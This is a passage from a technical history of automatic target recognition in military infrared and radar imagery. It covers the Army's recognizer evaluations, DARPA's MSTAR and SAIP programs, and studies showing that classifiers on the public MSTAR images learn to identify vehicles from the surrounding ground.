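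Covering the variations takes many images. A test crew that recorded each vehicle with the engine hot and cold, at four times of day, in two seasons, and wet and dry would have 32 combinations. At one image for every five degrees of aspect, that would take 2,304 images per vehicle at a single site and distance. The SIG set had between 874 and 1,468 per vehicle type.

Ground temperature caused problems for a detector that Der, Chan and colleagues developed for unmanned scout vehicles and described in *Automatic Target Acquisition of the DEMO III Program* (2002). They chose seven simple features by intuition and by how well each separated targets from background in the training images. The most important was the brightest pixel within a vehicle-sized rectangle, because an engine or exhaust pipe is often hotter than anything around it. They trained the detector on 1,225 images taken in April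 1992 in wooded hills at Fort Hunter Liggett, California, and tested it on images from Yuma, Arizona, in July and from Grayling, Michigan, in August.

The Michigan images were about as difficult as the training images, but the Yuma images were much harder because many patches of desert looked hotter than the vehicles. Der and colleagues judged that the detector was not sensitive to the background it had trained on, and they attributed the poor Yuma results to the difficulty of the images. They may be right, but checking this would require a second detector trained on Yuma images. If that detector did well at Yuma, the difficulty of the images would not explain the first detector's poor results.

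The brightest-pixel feature is close to a shortcut in the sense used here, because high heat is a good sign of a vehicle in California in April but a poor one in Arizona in July. It differs from the usual examples in that engineers chose it knowingly and the cue is part of the vehicle. A recognizer can therefore base its decision on the vehicle itself and still depend on a cue that works in only one season.

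What counts as clutter also depends on the cue a recognizer uses. Ratches and colleagues describe the American desert as difficult when the target is a person, because a cactus looks like one in infrared, and easy when the target is a vehicle, because little else there has a vehicle's shape. This is true for a recognizer that uses shape, but a desert in July has many false targets for one that uses heat.

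### What the Army tested indoors and what it kept secret

By 1997 the Army had evaluated more than 75 recognizers, many of them on a 400-to-1 scale model landscape at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Technicians hand-painted its vehicles, rocks and trees so that an ordinary television camera, with black and white reversed, would show them as a thermal camera shows real ones. Ratches and colleagues report that recognizers performed statistically the same on these pictures as on matching real thermal images.

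The model's great advantage was that testers could show a new system the same scenes they had shown a system years before. In the mid-1980s, systems that had to choose among a tank, a personnel carrier and a truck did little better than guessing, even though the testers had left clutter out of the scenes because it caused too many false alarms. From 1988 they included clutter, and recognition still improved, so an easier test does not explain the gains since then.

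The Army also tested people and machines on the same images, which had fairly little clutter. The table shows the average results. The naming scores count only targets that the person or machine had detected.

| Measure | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Named correctly, three choices | 70.5% | 66.3% |
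| Named correctly, eight choices | 28.9% | 58.6% |

A contractor could have used the first and third rows to advertise a machine as good as a human observer. The other two rows show 35 times as many false alarms and half the accuracy. In an extreme case, the machines correctly identified the M60 tank 67 percent of the time when they had three choices, but only 17 percent when they had eight, and they then called it an M163 anti-aircraft vehicle slightly more often than an M60. People got it right 77 percent of the time.

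People also mixed up different pairs of vehicles than the machines did. Ratches and colleagues thought that people and machines might be using different features of the target, but the test could not show which features the machines used.

Much less information is available from field trials. The 1997 review describes airborne trials over desert and over farmland in which adding a radar or laser sensor to the infrared camera cut false alarms, in some cases by a factor of ten. It gives false alarms for the desert trial only on a relative scale, which shows the improvement but not how many false alarms remained. Further details of the trials went into classified reports, as did much of the laboratory data.

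The situation was no better fourteen years later. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011), Ratches wrote that an unclassified paper could not give precise figures for current performance. He judged the reliability of these systems unacceptable in all but a few military situations, but admitted that this was hard to substantiate without the classified literature. He also wrote that false alarms in ground combat could be so frequent that the operator would switch the system off. His judgment is informed by his work inside the Army's program, but nobody outside the program can check it.

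Ratches wrote that a curve of detections against false alarms is "unique for the processor, scene, training set, and test set". Government evaluators and contractors regularly argued over whether the chosen images represented real operations. Bhanu (1986) had already asked, in *Automatic Target Recognition: State of the Art Survey*, whether an image database was representative, independent and large enough. Computer-generated scenes did not solve this problem. Ratches reports that recognizers detected about as many targets in them as in real images but had very different false-alarm rates, probably because the artificial backgrounds contained different things to mistake for a target.

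Secrecy also limited who could work on the problem. University groups could not get the military images, and Ratches complained that the Army had to make do with algorithms developed on civilian vehicles on American highways. The Army responded with a public collection of more than 300 gigabytes of infrared and visible images of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and people. DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, offers the collection on a page titled *ATR Algorithm Development Image Database*, which lists weather records and the targets' true identities and positions among the contents. *A Comparison of Target Detection Algorithms* (2019), which uses the collection, still described labeled infrared data as very limited and noted that algorithms trained on ordinary color photographs do not transfer readily to infrared.

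Safdar and colleagues used the same collection for their 2025 network, whose score collapsed half a kilometer beyond its longest training distance. Modern networks thus score almost perfectly on familiar conditions, but their scores still depend on how testers divide the data. A researcher could also use the weather records to hold out whole days or kinds of weather instead of distances. Holding out a site is harder because the collection is, by Ratches's description, a single data set for a single scenario.

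## The MSTAR program and SAIP: tests that moved away from training conditions

The Comanche tests changed the background, clutter and weather together, so nobody could tell how much each had lowered the scores. In the 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded two radar programs whose evaluators considered such changes more carefully. Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) ran from 1995 to 1999 and produced the most widely used public set of radar target images. It aimed to develop a new kind of recognizer that could handle situations nobody had recorded. Semi-Automated IMINT Processing (SAIP), where IMINT stands for image intelligence, used an older kind of recognizer to help two analysts and a supervisor write a target report in five minutes instead of thirty.

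### What can change between training and use

An operating condition is anything that affects how an image looks and can differ between collections. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* (Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, 2004) sorts the conditions in the public MSTAR images into three groups. Target conditions include the vehicle's type, version and attached equipment, and which individual vehicle it is. Sensing conditions include the depression angle. The environment group covers differences between the program's collections, which took place at two sites in different years.

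The program had begun with a longer list. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, described the changes that its recognizer would have to handle, which the program had chosen to reflect real battlefields. They used computer-generated radar images to show what each change does to a vehicle's appearance. Besides every aspect angle and a range of depression angles, the list included these conditions:

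| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Squint angle | How far the radar points ahead or behind instead of straight out to the side |
| Articulation | The position of movable parts, such as a turret or gun |
| Configuration | Attached equipment, such as fuel drums |
| Occlusion | Something hides part of the vehicle from the radar |
| Layover | Echoes from a tall object fall on top of the vehicle in the image |
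| Variation within a type | Differences between individual vehicles of the same type |

Layover happens because a radar places each echo by its distance. The top of a tree can be closer to an aircraft than the base is, so the treetop appears shifted toward the radar and may cover a vehicle there.

The size of a change matters as much as its kind. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a radar shadow of length

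h / tan θ

where θ is the depression angle. A tank 2.2 meters high casts a shadow of 7.2 meters at 17 degrees and 8.2 meters at 15 degrees. At 45 degrees the shadow is only 2.2 meters long, and the radar also sees much more of the tank's roof. The public MSTAR images include all three of these angles. A researcher who trains at 17 degrees and tests at 15 has changed the depression angle, but hardly changed the picture.

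Researchers now call a test like that one a standard operating condition (SOC), meaning its images were taken under nearly the same conditions as the training images. In an extended operating condition (EOC), they deliberately change something, such as the viewing angle or the vehicle's version. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares published methods under both.

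### A recognizer that predicts what it should see

Keydel and colleagues argued that a recognizer built on recorded examples can handle only the situations in its library. A library with one image for every five degrees of aspect, for example, needs 72 images per vehicle. Covering twelve turret directions raises that to 864. Including versions with and without fuel drums, and with and without side skirts, raises it to 3,456, and a crew has to record all of these images again for each new depression angle. Dudgeon called measuring, storing and modeling all such variations in combination "an onerous task indeed".

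MSTAR stored a three-dimensional computer model of each vehicle and calculated the radar image when needed. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, list six modules: focus of attention, indexing, search, predict, extract and match. The first two narrow down where to look and what the object might be. The other four then run in a loop. The search module proposes a hypothesis, such as a T-72 tank facing northeast with its turret turned left. The prediction module calculates which features that tank would produce, the extraction module measures the same features in the real image, and the matching module scores the agreement. The search module uses the score to choose the next hypothesis. Diemunsch and Wissinger (1998), in *Moving and stationary target acquisition and recognition (MSTAR) model-based automatic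 target recognition*, describe this as working in a "hypothesize-and-test manner".

Such a system can allow for a turret position that no test crew ever recorded. It also makes some shortcuts harder to learn, because a prediction calculated from a model of the vehicle contains no information about where a crew parked it. But developers still tune such systems on real images, and the model itself can be too narrow. Engineers made the models from photographs, blueprints and other intelligence, then checked them against a real vehicle. *Development of class models for model-based automatic target recognition* (Williams, Wojdacki and colleagues, 1999) pointed out that this ties a model to a single serial number, whereas vehicles on a battlefield vary. A model of one T-72 is still a better starting point than 72 pictures of it, because an engineer who knows that fuel drums matter can add them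 to the model.

### Separate names for separate questions

A program meant to work beyond its recorded data needed a way to test whether it did. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) proposed four measures of performance: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. The four measures were meant to make evaluators state how the test data related to the training data and to the conditions that developers had modeled.

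Roughly, accuracy concerns conditions that match the training data. Extensibility concerns conditions the developers modeled but had no recordings of, such as a new turret angle. Robustness concerns changes they neither recorded nor modeled, and utility concerns the mixture of conditions a user will meet. A random split of range images measures only accuracy, so a recognizer that relies on a shortcut can score well and still have very little utility.

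In November 1997 the program held an evaluation, which John Mossing and Timothy Ross reported on the following year. Scores were nearly perfect under conditions close to those in training. That was a good result for accuracy, as the term is used above, but it was not evidence that MSTAR had met its stated goals of recognizing occluded, articulated and variously configured targets.

The 1995 report by Ross and colleagues had gone further, with a proposal for finding out what a recognizer's features respond to. It divides everything that shapes an image into three sets. Class factors are what the system is trying to determine, such as the type of vehicle. Known factors, such as the depression angle, affect the image but are available to the system from the sensor. Noise factors are unknown and the system makes no attempt to determine them. Dents are an example. The evaluator changes one factor,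 forms the image again, extracts the features from both images and calculates

sensitivity = change in feature / change in factor.

A good feature varies a lot with class factors, varies little with noise factors, and responds to known factors in a way the system can predict.

Which differences count as noise depends on the stage of the search. Early on, the system only has to decide whether the object is a tank, so the exact variant and pose are noise, and a feature that responds to them makes the decision harder. Later, the system has to determine the variant, and the same response becomes useful.

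This procedure could expose a shortcut. Suppose an evaluator replaces the grass under a tank with gravel and keeps the tank, its pose and the radar fixed. A feature that changes a lot is responding to the ground. The evaluator might never notice this in ordinary range images, because the tank and its patch of ground always appear together. Changing only one of them separates their effects, as radar researchers do today in tests that cover the vehicle.

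Real images rarely differ in only one respect, so the evaluator needs simulated images, and the result depends on how well the simulation represents gravel. The procedure also examines features one at a time or in small sets, so it could miss a shortcut that comes from how a classifier combines many features that each look harmless. The report was a proposal written before the features existed, and it was not an official evaluation plan.

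They also wanted to check whether the system's stated confidence was accurate. If the software gives a range for each vehicle's orientation with 99 percent confidence, the true orientation should fall inside that range for about 990 of 1,000 chips. A recognizer that is often wrong at a new site could still be useful if its confidence dropped there too, because an analyst would know when to look more closely.

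By the end of the program, MSTAR had held regular independent evaluations for three years. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) lists a better understanding of independence among the main lessons. Contractors had chosen flattering test photographs in the 1960s, so the value of this lesson is clear.

### The SAIP classifier

The SAIP recognizer compared each chip with stored templates, as Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 system had, and made no predictions from models. Novak and colleagues built the templates from MSTAR images of ten vehicles, each of a different type, including tanks, troop carriers and howitzers. Each template was an average image of one vehicle at one aspect angle, and each vehicle had 72 templates, for a total of 720.

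To compare a chip with a template, the software calculates the mean squared error

E = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − tᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the chip, tᵢ is its brightness in the template, and N is the number of pixels. The vehicle may be slightly off center, so the software also slides the images against each other by up to 12 pixels in each direction, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 positions. The smallest error for each vehicle type becomes that type's confidence score. The type with the smallest error overall wins, unless even that match is too poor, in which case the answer is "unknown".

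Testing ten vehicle types at 72 angles and 625 positions took 450,000 comparisons per chip. Novak and colleagues therefore added a quick first pass on coarse images, which picked the five most likely types and estimated the vehicle's orientation. The second pass needed only 7,290 comparisons. This made the whole process about thirty times faster, but correct classification fell from 73.4 to 70.0 percent. The first pass ranked the right type first only 47.8 percent of the time, but ranked it in the top five 95.4 percent of the time. SAIP also showed analysts the best-matching templates beside the chip so they could check the classifier's choice.

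A template matcher can respond to something other than the vehicle, even though it has no hidden layers in which to form odd rules. Suppose a chip matches a template perfectly, except that the radar's calibration has drifted and made every pixel 20 percent too bright. The error is then 0.04 times the template's mean squared brightness instead of zero, although the vehicle is the same. Dudgeon warned about this kind of drift.

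The ground can affect the result too. At a ground pixel, where speckle makes the brightness vary around a mean μ with variance σ², the expected squared difference from a template value t is

σ² + (μ − t)².

The first term is the same for every template, so it doesn't favor any vehicle type. The second is smaller for templates whose ground was about as bright as the ground in the chip. If the test crew had recorded one type on wet grass and another on dry sand, a matcher that used the whole chip would be biased toward the first type whenever the chip showed wet grass. The effect is small for any one pixel, but it adds up because most of the pixels in a chip are ground.

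Both problems have partial remedies. *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness* (Worrell, Parker and Bryant, 1997) tested this kind of classifier on MSTAR's extended conditions, including depression angle and articulation. It reported that the classifier became more robust with suitable normalization, which evens out brightness, and segmentation, which separates the vehicle from its surroundings.

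### New vehicles and coarser images

Novak and colleagues first ran the classifier on its own training images to check that the code worked. They then tested it on eight vehicles it had no templates for. Six were other examples of types in its training set: two T-72 tanks and four infantry fighting vehicles (two BMP-2s and two M2s). The other two were confusers, for which the correct answer was "unknown".

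This is a stricter test than a random split. A test chip could not match a template merely because both showed the same dent, and each vehicle stood in its own place in the array. But all eighteen vehicles were at one site, Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, and the same radar recorded them in the same season. The comparison between the one-pass and two-pass classifiers used templates made from images at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images at 15 degrees.

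Novak and colleagues reported the number of chips behind every entry in their confusion matrices, so readers can calculate the results for each kind of vehicle. The table shows the share of chips that the one-pass classifier labeled correctly at three resolutions. The last column covers coarse images that the team sharpened with software.

| Test vehicles | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m, sharpened |
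|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 with fuel drums | 85% | 85% | 37% | 75% |
| T-72 without side skirts | 98% | 96% | 51% | 84% |
| Two BMP-2s | 98% | 92% | 52% | 78% |
| Two M2s | 99% | 92% | 47% | 72% |
| All eight, with confusers | 93.9% | 84.1% | 45.4% | 73.4% |

At the finest resolution, a different vehicle of the same type usually made little difference. The exception was the tank with fuel drums on its rear, which scored about 14 points below the other T-72. The classifier labeled 39 of its 255 chips "unknown" and none as another vehicle, so an analyst would have received an unidentified object instead of a false name. Missing skirts barely affected the score, although the T-72 in the training set had them. Each result comes from a single tank, so neither shows how drums or skirts affect T-72s in general.

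Resolution mattered far more. At 1.0 meter, the classifier misidentified the tank with fuel drums as another vehicle in 123 of 255 chips. The overall score was 45.4 percent, but a program that always answered "unknown" would have scored 25 percent, because about a quarter of the test chips showed confusers.

The reason is partly the number of pixels on the target. A tank about 7 meters long and 3.5 wide covers roughly 270 resolution cells at 0.3 meters, 98 at 0.5 and only 25 at 1.0. Dudgeon's rule of thumb was that template matching usually needs 50 to 100 pixels on the target. Novak and colleagues similarly concluded from their scores that reliable classification of these vehicles needs a resolution of 0.5 meters or better.

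This was a problem because the Global Hawk drone was to search wide areas at 1.0 meter resolution. Analysts could send the radar back for a second look at 0.3 meters, but only at places they already suspected. So the 45.4 percent applies to the search, which covered most of the ground, and the 93.9 percent only to the second looks.

To address this, the team used superresolution, which brings out finer detail in radar data than the usual processing does. It sharpened the 1.0-meter images to about 0.5 meters and raised the score from 45.4 to 73.4 percent. Images processed to 0.5 meters in the usual way scored 84.1 percent, so superresolution recovered about 70 percent of the difference. But the sharpened images had nine times as many pixels, and the classifier had to try nine times as many alignments, so it had to do 81 times as much work before the team added the quick first pass.

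Resolution is an operating condition, and lowering it can cause a large drop in performance without a shortcut. Novak and colleagues made new templates at each resolution, so the classifier never had to match a coarse image against a fine template. The coarse images held less information about the vehicles, which more varied training images would not have fixed.

This test covered some of the conditions on Keydel's list, namely variation within a type and one or two changes of equipment. Novak and colleagues reported no scores for turned turrets, partly hidden vehicles or steep depression angles, and did not claim to have covered them.

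### Three false alarms

The team tested the complete chain, from prescreener to classifier, on sharpened 1.0-meter data. The test set contained 1,528 target images and about 30 square kilometers of natural and man-made clutter. The prescreener flagged 905 objects in the clutter, and the discriminator rejected 875 of them. The classifier let through 3 of the remaining 30, at a setting that detected 80 percent of the targets.

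Those three are the only basis for the rate of 0.1 per square kilometer, and so for the estimate of 14,000 false alarms a day over the 140,000 square kilometers that the Global Hawk was to cover. At that rate, there would be a false alarm about every six seconds. How bad that would be depends on the number of real targets. If the area held 1,000 vehicles of interest, the system would report 800 of them along with the 14,000 false alarms, so about one report in eighteen would be real.

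But 14,000 is a very loose estimate, because a count of three could easily have been one or six. If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k false alarms is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the number to expect on average in 30 square kilometers. The 95 percent range for λ runs from 0.62, where a count of three or more would have only a 2.5 percent chance, to 8.77, where a count of three or fewer would. Scaled up to the daily area, that is roughly 3,000 to 41,000 false alarms. At the low end an analyst would see one every half minute, which a few people could perhaps handle. At the high end there would be one every two seconds.

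To measure the false-alarm rate to within about 20 percent, the team would have needed around 100 false alarms. That would have taken about 1,000 square kilometers of clutter, more than thirty times what they had. Measuring a lower false-alarm rate with the same precision would take even more clutter.

Even this wide range accounts only for chance variation in the count. It holds only if the rest of the 140,000 square kilometers resembles the ground near Huntsville. A city or a scrapyard could produce far more false alarms than the test area did, and open water almost none. The team also chose their thresholds using the scores of these same targets and clutter, which tends to make results look a little better than they would on new data.

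Other omissions may have made the results worse. Novak and colleagues left out modules from the full SAIP design that ruled out unsuitable terrain, compared the scene with earlier images and looked for vehicles grouped as an army unit would group them. Including these modules might have greatly reduced false alarms, though the paper gives no figure.

The radar imaged the targets and the clutter in different modes, keeping its beam on one place for the targets and sweeping it along a strip for the clutter. If the mode left any trace in the images, the software could have used it to separate targets from clutter without regard to the vehicles. Novak and colleagues don't discuss this. They brought both sets to the same resolution, which may have removed most of the difference, so the risk is probably small. Recording some vehicles in the same strips as the clutter would have ruled it out.

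The 1,528 images behind the detection rate all show the same six vehicles from different angles, so the sample size is closer to six than to 1,528 for predicting how the system would perform against an army. The margin of error would be about two percentage points if the images were independent, but the system could do much worse on a new vehicle with unfamiliar equipment, as it did on the tank with the fuel drums.

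### What the evaluators warned about

In 1998, when recognizers like SAIP's were the state of the art, Dudgeon wrote that running algorithms over large data sets may give little insight into situations missing from the test data. He instead favored a performance model, a calculation that estimates how well any recognizer could do under given conditions. He recommended that the field agree on a series of increasingly difficult problems and describe backgrounds and confusing objects better.

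Performance models take operating conditions as input and return the probability of each answer a recognizer might give. Progress on them was slow. Eighteen years after Dudgeon, Ross, Baker and colleagues (2016) wrote in *ATR performance modeling concepts* that many such models existed but that there was rarely one to fit a particular need. A model also needs data on how operating conditions affect the recognizer's scores, and recordings from only two sites provide little basis for predicting performance at a third.

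Wise and colleagues proposed that recognizers keep learning after deployment, because they saw it as a fundamental problem for almost any trained classifier that its training data may not completely represent the operational task. Their software package starts a system with only 72 chips of one T-72 at a single depression angle and 72 chips of the easiest clutter. The system then goes through ten "missions", which introduce other vehicles, harder clutter and confusers. For each chip, it must give the probability that a target is present before it receives the right answer, which it may use to improve.

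The package scores only the stated probabilities, with

(E + (1 − D)) / 2

where D is the area under the ROC curve that those probabilities produce and E is the typical gap between the probabilities the system states and how often targets are really there. Zero is perfect. A system that separates targets from clutter flawlessly but misjudges its own certainty still loses points. The score is calculated for each quarter of each mission, so a researcher can see whether the system recovers after conditions change.

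Wise and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in this design. The system receives perfect answers, which human analysts in the field could not supply. All the data were already public, so a developer could tune a system on the test images beforehand.

They also anticipated one shortcut. Each MSTAR image file has a header with details of the recording, and they instructed users not to combine its site, time or coordinates with prior knowledge of how the program had collected the data. Otherwise, someone who knew which vehicles had stood at which site could have guessed the vehicle without looking at the image. The rule did not cover the pixels, although the soil and vegetation they show around a vehicle also depend on the site. For their missions, Wise and colleagues assumed that the collection an image came from was "not a significant operating condition", and did not separate the Alabama and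 Florida images.

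## The public MSTAR images: classifiers that recognize the ground

Wise and colleagues told users not to exploit the file headers of the MSTAR images, but a classifier can also exploit the ground around a vehicle. In the most common test on these images, it can identify the vehicle's type from that ground far more often than by chance. Two researchers reported this in 2004, and the test remained the field's main benchmark for another two decades.

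### The standard split

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released part of the MSTAR collection to the public in the late 1990s. The standard test covers ten vehicle types: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four lighter armored vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23/4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). Researchers train a classifier on image chips taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test it on chips taken at 15 degrees. The full version has 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips.

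Both sets show the same individual vehicles. The serial numbers that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list show one vehicle for eight of the ten types and three each for the BMP-2 and the T-72. Many researchers use a smaller version with one vehicle per type, in which "T-72" means the tank with serial number 132. The test then measures whether a classifier can recognize ten particular vehicles again from almost the same angle.

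Each vehicle sits in the center of an image chip measuring 128 by 128 pixels. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, put the vehicle's size at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, or about a tenth of the chip. The rest is shadow and ground.

The ground is a problem only if it differs consistently between vehicle types. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that all the images of one type often share one background. That background is nearly the same in the training and test sets. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the grass affect how it reflects radar. If the BTR-70 stood on slightly thicker grass than the other vehicles, thick grass would predict "BTR-70" just as well at 15 degrees as at 17, because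 the two-degree change alters the speckle but barely affects the grass's average brightness or coarser texture.

Nobody outside the program can fully trace how the link between ground and vehicle arose because, as Shaya notes, the details of the collection that might explain it are not public.

### Scores without the vehicle

In *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (2004), Schumacher and Rosenbach compared results on the public MSTAR images with results on a set from QinetiQ, a British defense company. According to Shaya, they showed that several recognition methods scored high because the training and test images had the same background clutter. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions, and Schumacher and Schiller gave the same warning in a 2005 paper.

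Shaya measured the effect again in 2026 with a modern network, training and testing it separately on each kind of input in the table. Random guessing would be correct 10 percent of the time.

| What the network saw | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% |
| Central square of 64 pixels, with the vehicle | 98.5% |
| Everything outside that square | 74.9% |
| Everything outside a square of 96 pixels | 73.3% |

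Accuracy with the vehicle blanked out barely changed as the blank square grew from 64 to 96 pixels across, so the information is spread through the ground rather than concentrated in an object next to the vehicle. A smaller network lost more accuracy, but it still identified 39.9 percent of the vehicles correctly with a 112-pixel square, which leaves a border of ground only 8 pixels wide.

### Hiding parts of the chip from neural networks

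Neural networks became the dominant method on the MSTAR test from about 2016, and several groups studied which parts of the images these networks used. Heiligers and Huizing (2018), in *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*, used a heatmap method called Grad-CAM. By Shaya's account, their network classified 97.6 percent of the images correctly and relied on background clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. Accuracy was 97.2 percent when everything but the vehicle was masked out, and 77.0 percent when only the shadow was left.

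A network could score almost as well from the vehicle alone, yet the network given whole chips used the ground for more than half of the types, and nothing in its training discouraged this.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, criticized earlier researchers for ignoring the correlation between training and test clutter. Most of them had cropped the chips, which removes much of the ground but not all of it. A vehicle of 40 by 40 pixels fills only about a fifth of a common 88-by-88 crop. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on clutter alone, and Peng and colleagues report that its accuracy was over 40 percent.

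*Foliage penetration study using adapted SAR algorithm for munitions* gradually degraded the pixels of the vehicle and its shadow in MSTAR chips instead of removing the vehicle. Recognition dropped sharply once about half of those pixels were degraded. When a border of the original clutter stayed in place, however, scores remained artificially high until about 90 percent were degraded. Relying on the scores with the border would greatly overestimate how well a recognizer works on vehicles under trees.

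The most detailed masking study is Belloni, Aouf and colleagues' *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021). They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained it only on whole MSTAR chips. Then they used published outlines of the vehicle, shadow and clutter to black out every combination of these regions in the test chips. The table shows some of the results.

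| Vehicle type | Whole chip | Vehicle hidden | Clutter hidden | Clutter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| BTR-70 carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% | 70% |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 99% | 88% | 9% | 37% |
| D7 bulldozer | 100% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 97% | 97% | 34% | 97% |
| ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun | 99% | 4% | 99% | 4% |
| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% | 23% |

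Averaged over all ten types, hiding the clutter hurt recognition almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely by type. The network recognized the anti-aircraft gun and the bulldozer from the vehicle and its shadow, and the BRDM-2 mostly from its surroundings. Given the number of test chips of each type, the truck, the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2 account for about nine-tenths of the correct answers on clutter alone.

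The truck's 97 percent may not reflect a shortcut, although it looks like the most striking case of one in the table. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network might output "ZIL" whenever its confidence is low. It would then label nearly all the trucks correctly without having recognized anything. The full confusion matrix for the masked chips would settle this, because it would show how many tanks and carriers the network also labeled "ZIL".

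Belloni and colleagues also slid a small black square across the chips and recorded the network's accuracy at each position. For most vehicle types, accuracy dropped most when the square covered the vehicle, often its turret or cabin. For the BRDM-2 and BTR-70, covering a piece of ground lowered accuracy more than covering a piece of the vehicle. The same was true of four types for a second network, trained without randomly shifted copies of the images. Its ordinary test score was only about three points lower, so comparing the scores would reveal little about how differently the two networks worked.

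### Why the figures seem to conflict

Belloni and colleagues' network scored 23 percent on clutter alone, Zhou and colleagues' scored over 40 percent, and Shaya's scored 73.3 percent. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2 percent on the vehicle alone, while Belloni and colleagues' network scored 34 percent. The studies used different networks, which may explain some of these differences, but the main reason is probably a difference in study design.

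Heiligers and Huizing, Zhou and colleagues, and Shaya masked both the training chips and the test chips. This measures how much class information a region holds, or at least how much one kind of classifier can extract from it. Belloni and colleagues masked only the test chips, which measures how well a network trained on whole chips performs when a region is removed. That is closer to what a buyer would want to know, but it mixes two effects, because the network loses the information in the region and also receives a kind of image it was not trained on, with a large black area.

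The second effect can be large. In the table above, the network scored 29 percent on the BTR-70 with clutter and shadow visible, and 70 percent with clutter alone. Hiding more of the picture more than doubled the score, and a loss of information can't explain that increase.

Peng and colleagues demonstrate this more cleanly. They took networks trained on whole chips, cut out the clutter around each vehicle and its shadow in the test chips, and filled the gap in three ways. One network, A-ConvNet, lost 55.5 points of accuracy with a blank background, 47.6 with real clutter from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection, and 27.7 with artificial noise. All three tests removed the same information, but the blank background alone would have made the network seem about twice as dependent on clutter as noise alone would have.

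Real clutter lowered accuracy more than noise did in five of the six networks that Peng and colleagues tested. This makes sense if the networks had learned what each type's ground looks like, because noise only removes that clue, while grass from somewhere else can resemble the grass of the wrong vehicle. Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent when Geng, Xu and colleagues also swapped the clutter in test chips, in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (2023).

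The masks in both designs can also leave information about the vehicle in the image. A black patch cut to the exact outline of a tank still shows its shape. The outlines that Belloni and colleagues used come from computer models of the vehicles, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that some don't quite match the real image, so a few of the vehicle's echoes may remain outside the mask. Echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground before they return can also appear in the area labeled clutter, although they carry information about the vehicle. Shaya avoided most of this by blanking the same large square in every chip, and the score on what remained was still more than seven times chance.

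Dong and colleagues trained two networks on the central 40 by 40 pixels of each chip and then on progressively larger squares. Accuracy fell as the squares included more ground, which appears to contradict all the other experiments. They concluded that background can't help recognition and only interferes with it. The clutter-only results contradict the claim that it can't help, but the accuracy measurements may still be right, because an informative cue can also reduce accuracy. If the grass identifies the training chips almost perfectly but the test chips slightly less well, a network that relies on it will do a little worse than one that had to learn the vehicle. On MSTAR, the difference in accuracy between whole chips and vehicle-only chips is small and can favor either, and Shaya's network did slightly better on whole chips.

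### How much of the decision rests on clutter

Masking a single region can mislead when regions work together, as the table for the BTR-70 showed. Li and colleagues therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the clutter (C), the target (T) and the shadow (S), and the payoff v is the network's score for the correct type when it sees only the regions in brackets. The clutter's contribution is

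⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

This is the average gain from revealing the clutter over all six orders of revealing the three regions. Clutter comes first in two of these orders and last in two, so those terms have twice the weight of the others.

Li and colleagues applied this to eight networks. The table shows four of them.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
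|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXtTiny had the highest test accuracy of the eight networks and also relied the most on clutter. It scored one point higher than AM-CNN, which relied on clutter about half as much. Someone choosing between the two by their MSTAR scores would have picked the one that probably does worse on another field. Test accuracy and clutter share don't rise together across all eight networks, but the standard test clearly doesn't prevent this mistake.

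These figures agree with the masking results more closely than they seem to. Applying the same formula to the accuracies Belloni and colleagues measured, with 10 percent as the score for a completely black chip, gives 37.5 percent for clutter, 47 percent for the target and 15 percent for the shadow. These shares are close to A-ConvNet's, although Belloni and colleagues tested a different network, and Li and colleagues used A-ConvNet's internal scores instead of its accuracy. In both calculations, clutter accounts for somewhat more than a third of the network's performance.

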